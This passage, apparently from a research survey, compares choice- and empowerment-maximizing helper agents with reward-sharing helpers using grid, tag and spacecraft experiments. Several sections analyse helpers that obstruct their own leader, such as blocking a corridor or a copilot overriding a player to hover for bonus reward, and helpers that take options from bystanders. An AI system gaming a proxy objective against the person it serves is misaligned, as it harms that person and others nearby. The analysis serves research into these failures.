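The list can distort the score even if it includes everything the leader might want. If it has a hundred entries for different sandwiches and one for leaving the building, the helper has more reason to stock the kitchen than to unlock the exit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that dividing some goals more finely than others has this effect. They hope to draw the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so the helper wouldn't need data about the particular person.

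A goal-inferring helper also needs a list of possible goals, and it can get stuck after a wrong guess. A helper that maximizes attainment power never settles on a single guess, so it has an incentive to keep every listed goal attainable. This incentive doesn't extend to goals missing from the list.

The model of the leader's behaviour matters because attainment power depends on what the leader would manage to do, not just on what is possible. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a helper that decides how many options to offer. Each option achieves a different goal, and the leader is Boltzmann-rational, so it sometimes picks the wrong one. More options mean more attainable goals but also more mistakes. The best number is about

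$$k = \frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta = 2$, the best number of options is about six. Attainment power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. Empowerment would keep rising with every added option because it does not account for mistakes. If the leader chooses more carefully, with $\beta = 5$, the best number is about 147. A helper that wrongly assumed $\beta = 2$ could withhold more than a hundred options this leader could handle.

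The world model has to predict what would happen if the leader pursued goals that the helper may never have seen it pursue. The 2026 formulas also only work in a finite world where no state recurs, so that the helper can work backwards from the end. Heitzig and Potham leave methods for larger worlds to a later paper. They warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models and goal lists, and they call for independent attempts to find failures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

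Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise with goal inference. The helper could start by giving every goal equal weight, then adjust the weights as it watched the leader act. A helper that adjusted them quickly would behave much like a goal-inferring helper, while a slower one would keep more goals attainable in case the leader changed goals.

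## Choice-maximizing helpers compared with reward-sharing helpers

A reward-sharing helper receives the leader's reward during training, so it does not need a list of goals or a model of how the leader behaves. Comparing it with a choice-maximizing helper gives an idea of how much a helper loses by not knowing what the leader wants.

In principle, a choice-maximizing helper can't get the leader more reward than a reward-sharing helper can. The reward-sharing helper learns to maximize the discounted sum of the leader's rewards, which is almost exactly what researchers measure when they evaluate helpers. If the leader's policy is fixed and training finds the best policy for the helper, no other helper with the same observations can get the leader more discounted reward. Small differences can still appear because the final evaluation usually counts all steps equally, while training gives later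 steps less weight. If a choice-maximizing helper does much better, the most likely reason is that the reward-sharing helper's training fell far short of the best policy.

Reward sharing requires someone to write down the leader's reward and supply it throughout training. The helper can act without the reward after training, as Laidlaw and colleagues' building assistant did, but its learned behavior still depends on it. If the helper trained with a leader that ate only red apples, it will keep heading for red apples after the leader switches to green ones. It also learns any mistakes the designer made in writing the reward.

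### Other ways to reward help

Researchers have also tried to produce altruism without giving one agent another's whole reward. In peer-reward schemes, agents can reward each other as one of their actions. A leader could reward a helper for opening a door without anyone specifying beforehand why the door mattered, but the leader would have to notice the help and decide to reward it. Another approach uses simulated evolution to select agents' internal rewards over many generations. Concern for others can then spread if it makes groups more successful, though this approach still requires a measure of success.

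An agent with its own task also has to weigh that task against other agents' interests. *Be Considerate* adds the future reward that others can expect to the agent's own reward, with weights that the designer sets in advance. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the weight change with the situation. Their agent watches another agent that follows a fixed policy and estimates its reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The learning agent then trains on a mixture of the two rewards:

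$$R_{\text{mix}} = w\,R_{\text{own}} + (1-w)\,L\,\hat{R}_{\text{other}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\rho}}$$

The weight $w$ is the agent's degree of selfishness. The number $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1 and compares how good the next situation is for the other agent with how good it is for the learning agent. The designer sets $c$, which determines how sharply $w$ responds to $\rho$. With $c = 2$, $w$ is 0.88 when the other agent is much better off, 0.5 when the two do equally well, and 0.12 when the other is much worse off. The agent therefore looks after itself when helping would get it eaten by a predator, but gives priority to another agent in serious trouble.

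The factor $L$ rescales the inferred reward to the same overall size as the agent's own, which makes the two comparable but removes any real difference in how much is at stake for each agent. The method assumes that the same features of the environment matter to both agents, with different weights. Senadeera and colleagues tested their agent in settings where the agents could harm each other and in settings where one needed help. They found that it avoided harm and offered help without doing much worse at its own task.

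Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is harder if the agent cares about others, because its actions then reflect their interests as well as its own. Villin and Dimitrakakis therefore infer each agent's intrinsic reward and its degree of altruism together.

Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, use a condition from evolutionary biology to decide when a robot should help. Agent $i$ should help agent $j$ if

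$$r_{ij}B_j \ge C_i$$

where $B_j$ is the benefit to $j$, $C_i$ is the cost to $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is how closely they are related. One of their examples is a lioness who could feed her sister's starving cub. The benefit is one surviving cub, the cost to her own healthy cub's chances is equivalent to a quarter of a cub, and the relatedness is a half. Since a half is more than a quarter, she should feed it.

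For robots, Butler and Egerstedt replace relatedness with the importance of $j$'s task divided by the importance of $i$'s. A robot with a task of importance 1 would accept up to 4 units of cost to give 1 unit of benefit to a robot with a task of importance 4. They simulated two robots that had to swap places and would normally block each other. The rule resolved the deadlock when both tasks were equally important. When one task was less important, the robot with that task backed up and took the longer detour.

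A choice-maximizing helper has no task of its own, so its cost $C_i$ is close to zero, and under the rule it should take any action that benefits the leader. Applying the rule still requires a measure of that benefit. Butler and Egerstedt calculate it from known destinations, Senadeera and colleagues infer it from behaviour, and Franzmeyer and colleagues use the leader's choice instead.

### Foraging for apples

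Franzmeyer and colleagues compared choice-maximizing and reward-sharing helpers in three games, in addition to the simpler tests in the door grid. The first is level-based foraging, a standard test of cooperation in which agents collect apples on a grid. In their version, the two agents can collect an apple only if both stand next to it at the same time, on different sides.

The researchers first trained two agents that received the same reward for each apple. They then froze the policy of one, which became the leader, and replaced the other with an untrained helper. The reward-sharing helper received the leader's reward for apples, while the choice-maximizing helper was rewarded according to the leader's immediate choice, computed from the leader's policy. A helper that moved at random was the lower baseline.

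The leader earned nearly as much reward with the choice-maximizing helper as with the reward-sharing one. This is substantial because the leader earned only about 4 per cent of the normalized reward with a random partner. The choice-maximizing helper had to learn where to stand and when from a training signal that was not defined in terms of apples.

The helper could learn this from the rise in immediate choice that follows each apple. If a waiting leader stays put 90 per cent of the time and takes each of its four other actions 2.5 per cent of the time, its immediate choice is 0.67 bits. If it then takes each of two equally attractive directions 45 per cent of the time and splits the remaining 10 per cent evenly among three unattractive actions, its immediate choice is 1.53 bits. The helper gains by ending the wait, even though it doesn't know what the leader was waiting for.

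The leader had learned with a cooperative partner, so a helper could do well by learning to go wherever the leader was waiting. A hand-written rule that sent the helper to the free side of the apple nearest the leader would be a useful baseline to add, because it would show how much of the task consists of following the leader.

Before the comparison, the leader and its first partner had learned to cooperate in this game from a shared reward. This made the reward-sharing helper a strong baseline, and the choice-maximizing helper did not beat it.

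### Distributing resources

In the resource-allocation game, a failure occurs when one of the two consumers tries to take a resource that isn't available. The helper therefore has to learn which resources each consumer tends to take.

| Helper | Failure rate | Reduction compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Random allocation | 33.6% | – |
| Reward sharing | 8.1% | 76% |
| Choice-maximizing versions | 7.1–8.2% | 76–79% |

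All the trained helpers prevented at least three-quarters of the failures that occurred under random allocation. The best choice-maximizing version failed one percentage point less often than the reward-sharing helper, and the worst failed slightly more often. Franzmeyer and colleagues don't state how many training runs these rates come from, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

Even if training runs did not differ, a gap of one percentage point would be hard to measure. If each rate came from 1,000 independent attempts to take a resource, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the gap. With 10,000 attempts per rate, it would be about 0.4 points, but a new training run could still change which rate is higher.

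The game suits a choice-maximizing helper because the helper can learn almost everything it needs from the consumers' habits. A consumer's behavior closely matches its preferences, so if it usually takes apples, supplying apples helps it. A consumer that took bread only because apples had never been available would be harder to help.

### Shielding a leader from pursuers

Tag produced a very different result. In this game, pursuers chase the leader across a continuous playing field with obstacles. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) describes the standard version, called Simple Tag. The pursued agent is faster than its pursuers and loses 10 points each time one hits it, while the pursuers gain 10. The obstacles are large, and there are penalties for leaving the field.

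Franzmeyer and colleagues adapted this game by adding three helpers that could get in the pursuers' way. The pursuers and the leader had trained before the helpers arrived. One group of helpers received the leader's reward, so they lost points when pursuers caught it. The other group received the leader's immediate choice. The outcome was the number of catches per episode:

| Helpers | Catches per episode | Reduction |
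|---|---|---|
| None | 7.55 | – |
| Three reward-sharing helpers | 6.94 | 8% |
| Three choice-maximizing helpers | 2.87 | 62% |

The figure for the choice-maximizing helpers comes from version 3 of the paper.

The choice-maximizing helpers prevented almost eight times as many catches as the reward-sharing helpers, but this shows that choice was easier to learn from in this game, not that it was a better objective. The reward-sharing helpers trained on the leader's own reward, yet they were barely better than no helpers at all. They would have earned far more of that reward by copying the choice-maximizing helpers, which had the same bodies and played on the same field, so they evidently learned little during training.

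In Du and colleagues' block grid, by contrast, the oracle beat the empowerment helper because it knew the goal from the start and didn't have to learn from occasional rewards.

### Does a more frequent signal explain the result?

Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the choice-maximizing helpers did better in tag because they received an informative reward at every step, whereas catches are rare. Researchers call a frequent reward dense and an infrequent one sparse. With a sparse reward, an agent may take many actions before it learns whether any of them helped.

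This explanation is plausible, but catches weren't rare in every sense. An unprotected leader was caught between seven and eight times per episode, so the reward-sharing helpers must have received the penalty repeatedly, unlike an agent in a large maze that might never find the single apple at the end.

The number of catches also varies by chance, which makes small improvements hard to notice. If catches were independent random events, the variance of the number per episode would equal its average. Telling an average of 6.94 from one of 7.55 at two standard errors would then take about 156 episodes with each kind of helper, while telling 2.87 from 7.55 would take about two. Helpers would therefore get clear confirmation once they shielded the leader well, but almost none when they had just begun to improve. Real catches probably come in clusters, which would make the early signal even noisier.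 Learning algorithms use information from individual steps as well as totals, so these numbers only illustrate the difficulty.

Immediate choice responds sooner. If a pursuer is close on the leader's left, the leader may run right 90 per cent of the time. Its immediate choice is then about 0.67 bits if its other four actions are equally likely. If a helper blocks the pursuer and the leader no longer prefers any of the five actions, its immediate choice rises to 2.32 bits. The helper therefore receives a higher reward within a step or two, whether or not the pursuer would have caught the leader.

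A frequent reward must also be informative, since a random number at every step would be just as frequent. Immediate choice is useful in tag because it tends to fall when the leader is in danger. The leader's policy networks reflect what the leader learned about danger from its own reward, so the choice-maximizing helpers received that knowledge indirectly. The reward-sharing helpers received only the penalties and had to learn which situations led to penalties.

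The two groups differed in their objective, in how often they received useful feedback, and in how much of the leader's knowledge that feedback contained. The experiment can't separate these effects. A further experiment could isolate the effect of feedback frequency by giving the choice-maximizing helpers their accumulated score only at the end of each episode. If their advantage disappeared, Franzmeyer and colleagues' explanation would have much better support.

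The results in the other two games, foraging and resource allocation, fit the explanation. The reward-sharing helpers learned well in both, and the choice-maximizing helpers did about as well. If choice were the better objective in general, the choice-maximizing helpers should have had a clear lead in those games too.

### What a fairer comparison would need

The simplest addition would be to keep training both groups in tag until neither improved, and to plot the number of catches along the way. If the reward-sharing helpers caught up, maximizing choice would have saved training time. If they stayed near 6.94 catches, they might be stuck with a poor strategy that small changes couldn't improve.

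The researchers could also give the reward-sharing helpers more frequent feedback without changing their objective. Potential-based reward shaping does this by assigning each state a score $\Phi(s)$ and adding a bonus whenever the score changes:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If $\Phi$ is the distance from the leader to the nearest pursuer and the discount factor is 0.9, pushing the pursuer back from a distance of 2 to a distance of 3 gives the helper a bonus of $0.9 \times 3 - 2 = 0.7$. Letting the pursuer move from 2 to 1 gives a penalty of 1.1. The helper gets this feedback long before a pursuer catches the leader.

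The bonuses don't change which policy is best. When a helper adds them up over time, the score for each later state enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so every policy earns the same amount from a given start. Researchers could even use the leader's immediate choice as $\Phi$. Both groups would then get frequent feedback from the same policy networks, but one would ultimately maximize choice and the other the leader's reward. Any difference remaining after thorough training would be much better evidence about the objectives.

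The comparison would be less predictable if the leader were also learning. Reward sharing is guaranteed to do at least as well as choice maximization only when the leader's policy is fixed and training finds the best response to it. Suppose a helper and a leader are both learning to forage. A near apple is worth 1 and a far apple is worth 3, each takes two agents to collect, and there is time to collect only one. If both agents have learned to go to the near apple, neither gains by going to the far one alone, so they may keep collecting 1 when they could collect 3. An experiment would be needed to find out whether a choice-maximizing helper would avoid this outcome or settle on a different poor one.

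Tag would also need adaptive pursuers. Pursuers that never met a helper during training may not be able to get around one that blocks their path, but they might learn to with practice. Freezing some of the agents is a common simplification. For example, *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* trains all the agents in tag together, then freezes the pursued agent's policy while two pursuers learn to cooperate.

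These changes would all make reward sharing a stronger competitor. But the case for maximizing choice is that the true reward is often unavailable, and the reward-sharing helpers in the 2022 games had the leader's exact reward. A realistic test would sometimes give them the wrong reward. Suppose the leader's apple is behind one of two doors. A reward-sharing helper opens the door its designer specified, while a choice-maximizing helper opens both, which delays the leader by two steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the delay reduces the apple's value to the leader by about 10 per cent. If the leader gets no apple when the reward-sharing helper opens the wrong door, the choice-maximizing helper is better for the leader whenever the designer specifies the wrong door more than about 10 per cent of the time.

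Later work has addressed parts of this problem. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* compared an empowerment-based helper with one that inferred a reward, which is closer to the case where nobody can supply the true reward. An anonymous report, *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), describes a two-player grid game in which a helper learned to support a leader without seeing its goal. The researchers drew new goals during training so that the helper would not favour the common ones. The game tests whether a helper can cope with hidden and changing goals, but it doesn't repeat the tag comparison.

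The choice of games matters too, because in all three of the 2022 games the leader's success depended heavily on the helper. The foraging leader couldn't collect any apples alone, the consumers could take only what the helper supplied, and in tag, pursuers repeatedly caught the leader when it had no protection. Almost any helper that gave these leaders more freedom would have improved their results. A fairer set of games would include some in which the leader can succeed alone and the helper does best by not interfering.

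## When the helper hinders its own partner

In one test by Franzmeyer and colleagues, the leader needs no help. In this gridworld, called Dead End, the leader can walk alone to its apple at the end of a narrow corridor, and the helper only has to stay out of the corridor. In the Door grid, by contrast, the leader can't get anywhere unless the helper stands on the switch.

The researchers trained helpers in both grids with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. In the Door grid, short-sighted helpers left the door shut. The failure was worse in Dead End, where a helper with a short horizon and the higher discount factor stood in the entrance to the corridor and kept the leader from its apple, because the leader would have little choice inside the corridor. A long horizon with the higher discount factor gave good results in both grids, and the reward-sharing helper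 always succeeded.

A helper can make the leader worse off by blocking the corridor, which takes away an apple the leader would otherwise have had. If the helper only ignores the switch, the leader is no worse off than if it were alone with a closed door.

### Why blocking scores higher

In this example, a five-by-five-cell room has a four-cell corridor leading off the middle of one side. The leader is in the room, just outside the corridor, and is about to walk to the apple at the corridor's far end and stay there. The helper can stand either in the first cell of the corridor or in a far corner of the room. The helper's reward is discrete choice, counted here in cells.

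With a horizon of 3, a blocked leader can reach 14 cells, all in the room. It keeps trying to enter the corridor and never gets anywhere, so the helper earns 14 at every step. If the helper stays in the corner, the score starts at 17, because three corridor cells are also within reach. It then falls to 13, 8, 5 and 4 as the leader walks towards the apple, and stays at 4. With a discount factor of 0.7, the two totals are

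$$\text{block: } \frac{14}{1-0.7} \approx 46.7$$

$$\text{give way: } 17 + 0.7 \times 13 + 0.7^2 \times 8 + 0.7^3 \times 5 + \frac{0.7^4 \times 4}{1-0.7} \approx 34.9$$

The helper therefore does better by blocking. The same calculation for the other settings gives these totals:

| Horizon | Discount factor | Block | Give way | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | Give way |
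| 1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 | Block |
| 3 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 18.4 | Give way |
| 3 | 0.7 | 46.7 | 34.9 | Block |
| 12 | 0.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 | Give way |
| 12 | 0.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 | Give way |

A horizon of 12 reverses the result because the leader can then reach every free cell from anywhere on the map, including the end of the corridor, so walking to the apple no longer reduces its measured choice. The score is 28 cells at every step if the helper gives way (29 cells minus the one the helper occupies) and 25 if it blocks.

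With a short horizon, a low discount factor also keeps the helper out of the corridor, but only because the helper gives almost no weight to anything after the first step. Blocking removes three cells from the leader's reach immediately, while the gain from keeping the leader in the room comes later. The same setting would give a helper little reason to walk to a distant switch in the Door grid. Raising the discount factor to get the door open makes blocking more attractive unless the horizon is also long.

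### The variance method on the same grids

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested Du and colleagues' variance-based method at horizons from 1 to 12. The helper opened the door at horizons 2 to 5 and avoided blocking the corridor only at horizons 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids.

Longer horizons made this method worse but made the choice scores more reliable. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute the failures to the approximation, which mixes the helper's empowerment with the leader's. The variance includes both agents' positions, so a helper can earn reward by keeping many future positions available to itself.

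A simple calculation suggests why the horizon would matter. If the helper moves left or right at random along an open line, the variance of its position is 1 after one step and 12 after twelve. If the leader moves at random in a three-cell corridor, the variance of its position levels off at about 0.67. At long horizons, most of the total variance can come from the helper. The effect would be smaller in the actual grids, where walls restrict both agents, and the comparison doesn't separate this cause from the other weaknesses of variance as a measure. But it does show that a method that freed trapped leaders in nearly every trial of its own test could obstruct a leader that was already free.

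### A leader that has made up its mind

Immediate choice falls as the leader becomes more certain about what to do, so it depends on how much the leader wants the apple, whereas the corridor calculation only counts cells.

A leader with four moves and no preference among them has 2 bits of immediate choice. If it then detects an apple and takes one of the moves with probability 0.97 and each of the others with probability 0.01, it has about 0.24 bits. The leader still has the same four moves, and they lead to the same places. Only its preferences have changed, but the helper measures this as a loss of almost nine-tenths of the leader's choice.

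The helper could raise the score again by stepping in front of the leader. Suppose the leader then takes each of two ways round the helper 48 per cent of the time, and each of its other two moves 2 per cent of the time. The leader's immediate choice is now 1.24 bits, about five times as high as when its path was clear.

Whether the helper gains from obstructing the leader in the long run depends on what the leader would do after reaching the apple. Suppose the apple is five steps away and the leader will be completely undecided again after eating it. If the helper gives way, it earns 0.24 bits per step for five steps and 2 bits per step from then on. If it can keep obstructing the leader, it earns 1.24 bits per step throughout. Giving way scores higher only if the discount factor is above about 0.89. If the leader instead stays beside the apple with nothing else to pursue, its immediate choice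 remains at 0.24 bits, and obstruction scores higher at any discount factor.

A helper in the foraging game had a reason to let the leader finish, because other apples usually remained. A helper trained in a game with a single apple would lack that incentive.

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* doesn't escape the problem. It maximizes effective empowerment, and an action can't carry more information than its own entropy, so

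$$I(a_L;\, s^+ \mid s) \le H(a_L \mid s)$$

The right-hand side is immediate choice, so a leader that takes one move 97 per cent of the time has at most 0.24 bits of effective empowerment at that step, however much control it has over the outcome. Under the original definition of empowerment, which doesn't depend on the leader's policy, a leader whose four moves lead to four distinct places has 2 bits even if it almost always takes the same one.

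### Goals that use up options

The original definition also has trouble when the leader's goal requires it to give up options. Du and colleagues conceded this when reviewers asked about situations where empowerment could be misleading, and gave the example of a goal inside a tunnel. The leader loses empowerment by entering the tunnel, so a helper that maximizes the leader's empowerment has a reason to keep it out.

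If the leader can turn round in the tunnel, a long horizon solves the problem, as it did in Dead End. But suppose the leader can only move forwards or stay put once it has entered the four-cell corridor from the earlier example. With a horizon of 12, the helper still earns 25 at every step if it blocks. If it gives way, it earns 28 while the leader is outside, then 4, 3 and 2, and 1 at every step after that. At a discount factor of 0.7, blocking is worth 83.3 and giving way only 33.8. A longer horizon wouldn't change this, because the leader can never return to the room.

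Pursuing many ordinary goals reduces a person's options. Someone who hands in an exam can't change the answers, and someone who boards a train can't get off until the next station. A helper that kept people on the platform would therefore give them more options than one that let them travel.

Du and colleagues saw a version of this in their spacecraft game. When they weighted the variance bonus too heavily, the copilot tended to override the player and hover in the air. A reviewer had predicted this incentive. As the craft nears its landing site, more of the sampled futures end in the same place, so the variance falls when the player is about to succeed.

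The copilot can get more reward by hovering than by landing, even when the reward for landing is large, because it collects the bonus at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step forever is worth as much as an immediate reward of 100 for landing. The game's time limit would lower the bonus total, but a copilot could still do well by never landing.

The researchers dealt with this by keeping the bonus small. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated players and got the best results at 0.001. At that weight, a simulated player that chose a wrong action 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 30.7 per cent of episodes, compared with 8.5 per cent when the copilot had no bonus. A player that repeated its last action 85 per cent of the time did about equally well with either copilot. Human players' comments suggest that the bonus still had a drawback at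 this weight. The copilot made the craft steadier but left them less control over its sideways thrusters, though most managed to work with it.

Zhao points out in an online comment on this experiment that an AI that pursues only a simple form of human empowerment can prevent people from achieving their goals, because achieving a goal may reduce their remaining options. The small bonus worked in the spacecraft game because the copilot also had a reward for landing, which a helper that doesn't know the goal would lack.

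### Longer horizons

Franzmeyer and colleagues address the blocked corridor with a sufficiently long horizon and a high discount factor. This worked in their grids, but the horizon needed depends on the layout. If the corridor in the earlier example had 40 cells, a leader at the far end could reach only 13 cells within 12 steps, while a leader shut in the room could reach 25. A helper with a 12-step horizon and a discount factor of 0.99 would again do better by blocking, although the same horizon worked in the shorter corridor.

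A long horizon also doesn't make the helper take into account what is in a cell. Suppose the corridor is a one-cell alcove containing the apple. If the helper stands in the alcove, the leader can reach all 25 cells of the room. If the helper stands in a corner of the room, the leader can reach the other 24 cells and the alcove, which is also 25. The helper therefore has no reason to leave the alcove, even though it is the only cell that matters to the leader.

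Entropic choice has a further problem, because a determined leader is predictable over long periods as well as short ones. If it nearly always reaches the apple within 12 steps and stays there, its 12-step entropy is close to zero. A longer horizon captures the freedom the leader would have if it wandered, but only when the score counts places the leader seldom goes.

### Limits on what the helper may do

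The researchers also propose constrained optimization, in which an agent maximizes its objective while keeping some other quantity within a limit. The result depends on which quantity the designer limits. One option is to require that the leader can reach at least as many states as it could if the helper stood out of the way.

In the example with a horizon of 3, this rule would forbid blocking as soon as the leader arrived at the corridor, because blocking cuts the number of reachable cells from 17 to 14. The rule would apply even though the helper could make up for the loss later. It would still allow the helper to stand on the switch in the Door grid, since that adds cells without removing any the leader could reach alone.

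The rule would also handle the one-way corridor, which longer horizons can't. It limits only the options that the helper takes away, so the leader is still free to enter the corridor and give up some of its own. The same limit would stop a helper from holding a passenger back on the platform.

However, the rule is hard to state precisely. The helper always occupies some cell, so the designer has to let it block at least one, and it may then stand in the alcove. The helper also needs to predict what the leader could do without it, which is straightforward on a grid but not in a house where the two have lived together for years. A strict version would also forbid some real help. A helper that can hold open only one of two doors would have to leave the leader with the door it already has, even if the other led to a much larger space. If the designer relaxes the limit to allow such exchanges,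 it will also allow some harmful ones.

### Combining choice with goal inference

Du and colleagues propose hybrids of goal inference and empowerment as future work, because the two approaches fail in different situations. They note that a goal-inferring helper that got stuck after pushing a block onto the leader's goal could recover by switching to empowerment. They also suggest mixing local and global planning but don't work out how a helper would decide between the two.

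Zhao describes a switch in the opposite direction. The AI would normally maintain a person's empowerment, but when a higher-level module detected that the person intended to commit to a course of action, the AI would try to infer their goal and help them achieve it. Zhao thinks this would be problematic for many other reasons, including ones familiar from the wider discussion of AI alignment.

The Dead End grid is a favourable case for such a switch. Suppose the helper initially thinks the leader is equally likely to want to enter the corridor or stay in the room. If the leader takes a step towards its goal 73 per cent of the time and away from it otherwise, five steps in a row towards the corridor raise the probability that it wants to enter to over 99 per cent. The helper only has to recognize that the leader wants to get past, so it doesn't need to know about the apple.

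A leader whose next action is easy to predict often has a strong preference, so a helper could treat a fall in the leader's immediate choice as a signal to stop interfering. But the same fall can mean that the leader is in trouble. In tag, a leader fleeing a pursuer is just as predictable, and the best thing a helper can do is block the pursuer. The entropy of the leader's next action doesn't show whether the leader is heading for something it wants or escaping something it fears. A helper could tell these apart with a model of what leaders usually seek and avoid, but such a model is a large part of what it would need to infer the leader's goals.

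Heitzig and Potham give reasons to be cautious about relying on inferred goals: people's preferences change, their behaviour may not reveal them, and any prediction of them remains uncertain. The risk for a hybrid is that it correctly recognizes that a person has committed to a goal but misidentifies the goal. A person who walks quickly towards the station may be catching a train or meeting somebody who is arriving on one. Holding the station door open helps in both cases, but buying a ticket helps only if the person is catching a train. A hybrid could therefore use inference only to decide when to get out of the way, and leave the choice of goal to the leader.

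### Choosing the horizon without knowing the goal

In the grid experiments, the researchers judged a horizon by whether the leader got its apple, and they knew where the apple was. Du and colleagues likewise found the best weight for their bonus by counting successful landings. A designer who doesn't know what the leader wants can't use either test, and choice-maximizing helpers are meant for such designers.

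This is a serious problem for the variance method. Of the horizons from 1 to 12, only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids, and a designer could not have identified it from the variance itself.

The designer needs less luck with the choice scores. On a small map where the leader can always turn back, the designer can set a horizon long enough for the leader to get from any cell to any other, which requires a map but no information about the goal. Ten steps are enough in the four-cell corridor example. The designer could also watch how long the leader's journeys usually take and choose a comfortably longer horizon. Those times reveal something about how far away the leader's goals are, but not what they are. In a building or a city, predicting that far ahead would take a lot of computation and be unreliable, so the designer would have to use a shorter horizon.

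A designer could also test several horizons on many invented goals. If these were spread evenly over the 29 cells of the example, the leader could reach its goal 86 per cent of the time with a helper that always blocked the corridor, compared with 97 per cent with a helper in a far corner. That difference might seem acceptable if the helper was useful elsewhere, but a real leader whose kitchen was at the end of the corridor could never reach it. The test depends on the designer's guess about which goals are common, so it requires some of the knowledge that the method was supposed to do without.

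When a goal can't be undone, the designer needs to know the leader's intentions as well as the distances involved. A horizon of any length gives the helper a reason to keep the leader out of the one-way corridor. This obstructs the leader if it means to go in and protects it otherwise.

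## When helping one agent takes options from another

The helper in Franzmeyer and colleagues' 2022 paper maximizes a sum that includes only the leader's choice, so options that a third agent gains or loses don't count. This was useful in the game of tag, where helpers protected the leader by getting in its pursuers' way and received no penalty for reducing the pursuers' freedom.

The helpers would have the same incentive to block passers-by as they had to block the pursuers. If someone fetching a coffee crosses the leader's path and reduces the leader's choice from 2 bits to 1, the helper gains 1 bit per step by blocking that person.

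*When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reported this problem for helpers that maximize one person's empowerment. The researchers were interested in caregiving, where a robot shares a home with relatives and carers as well as the person it helps. A longer paper followed in November 2025. Its 2026 version, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem and a much larger set of test layouts.

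### What counts as disempowerment

Yang and colleagues measure the bystander's effective empowerment at every step of an episode and add up the discounted values. Writing $J_B$ for this total, the disempowerment that a trained helper causes is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_h)$$

where $\pi_h$ is the trained helper's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy of a reference helper in the same environment. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained helper disempowers the bystander. The leader and the bystander follow the same policies in both cases, so any difference comes from the helper.

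Counting reachable states would detect the loss if boxes left the bystander unable to move, but it can miss other losses. Suppose a bystander can choose between two rooms, and a helper then starts steering it into one of them at random. The bystander can still end up in either room, so the count remains 2. But its actions no longer affect which room it enters, so its effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to zero.

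The result also depends on the reference helper, which acts at random in the experiments. Suppose a box traps the bystander, and a random helper moves the box early in half of all episodes, giving the bystander 2 bits per step from then on. The bystander then averages about 1 bit per step with the reference helper. If a trained helper never touches the box, the bystander gets zero. This counts as disempowerment even though the trained helper did nothing to the bystander. It would not count as disempowerment if the reference were an absent helper.

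### When small trade-offs add up

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which help the leader at the bystander's expense. Compared with what the reference helper would do, such an action raises the leader's present and future empowerment by at least some fixed amount and lowers the bystander's by at least another. By the theorem, the bystander loses overall if the trained helper takes trade-off actions so much more often than the reference helper that the bystander's resulting losses exceed its gains elsewhere.

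For example, suppose the trained helper takes six more trade-off actions than the reference helper, after discounting, and each takes at least half a bit from the bystander. The bystander then loses at least 3 bits from these extra actions. If it gains at most 2 bits from everything else the helper does, it ends up disempowered.

This is little more than arithmetic, and it doesn't predict how often a helper will find such actions worthwhile. But it shows that no single action has to do much damage. The size of the leader's gain also doesn't enter the final comparison, so a helper can disempower a bystander for very small benefits to the leader.

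### Three agents and some boxes

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid environments with walls and boxes. Each contains a leader, a bystander and a helper. When the leader or the bystander reaches its own goal cell, it gets a reward of 1 and a new goal appears for it in another open cell. Neither agent's reward depends on the other's. Boxes block both of them, and only the helper can move the boxes.

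The helper's abilities vary:

| Version | What the helper can do |
|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around the grid and push or pull a box next to it |
| Push Adjacent | Walk around the grid and push a box next to it |
| Move Any | Move any box to a neighbouring free cell, without occupying a cell itself |
| Move Any and Freeze | Do the same, and also freeze the bystander for four steps |

The leader and the bystander learn first, while the helper acts at random. The researchers then freeze both policies and train the helper. For the 2026 version, they generated 400 layouts on five-by-five grids and measured empowerment over a three-step horizon. They compared helpers that maximize the leader's empowerment with helpers they call goal-inferring, which in fact observe the leader's goal, so wrong guesses about the goal can't explain any harm they do.

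Across the conditions they tested, the share of layouts in which the helper disempowered the bystander was as follows:

| Helper | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the leader's empowerment | 27% | 56% |
| Knows the leader's goal | 49% | 96% |

Chance in generating the layouts can't account for differences this large, because even if each rate came from only 100 layouts, its standard error would be at most 5 percentage points. The rates also varied with the helper's objective on the same layouts, so the shape of the grid alone doesn't determine whether a bystander loses out.

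A helper that knew the leader's goal was more likely to harm the bystander. A plausible reason is that it needs to clear only one route and can leave boxes anywhere else. A helper that maximizes the leader's empowerment has a reason to keep more of the grid open, and the bystander can often use the same space.

These rates apply only to the test suite and aren't estimates for homes or offices. Three agents and several boxes share 25 cells, which leaves little room to pass, and the leader starts out trapped, so the helper has to rearrange something to be useful. The rates also count a slight loss of options the same as a complete one.

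### How the bystander loses out

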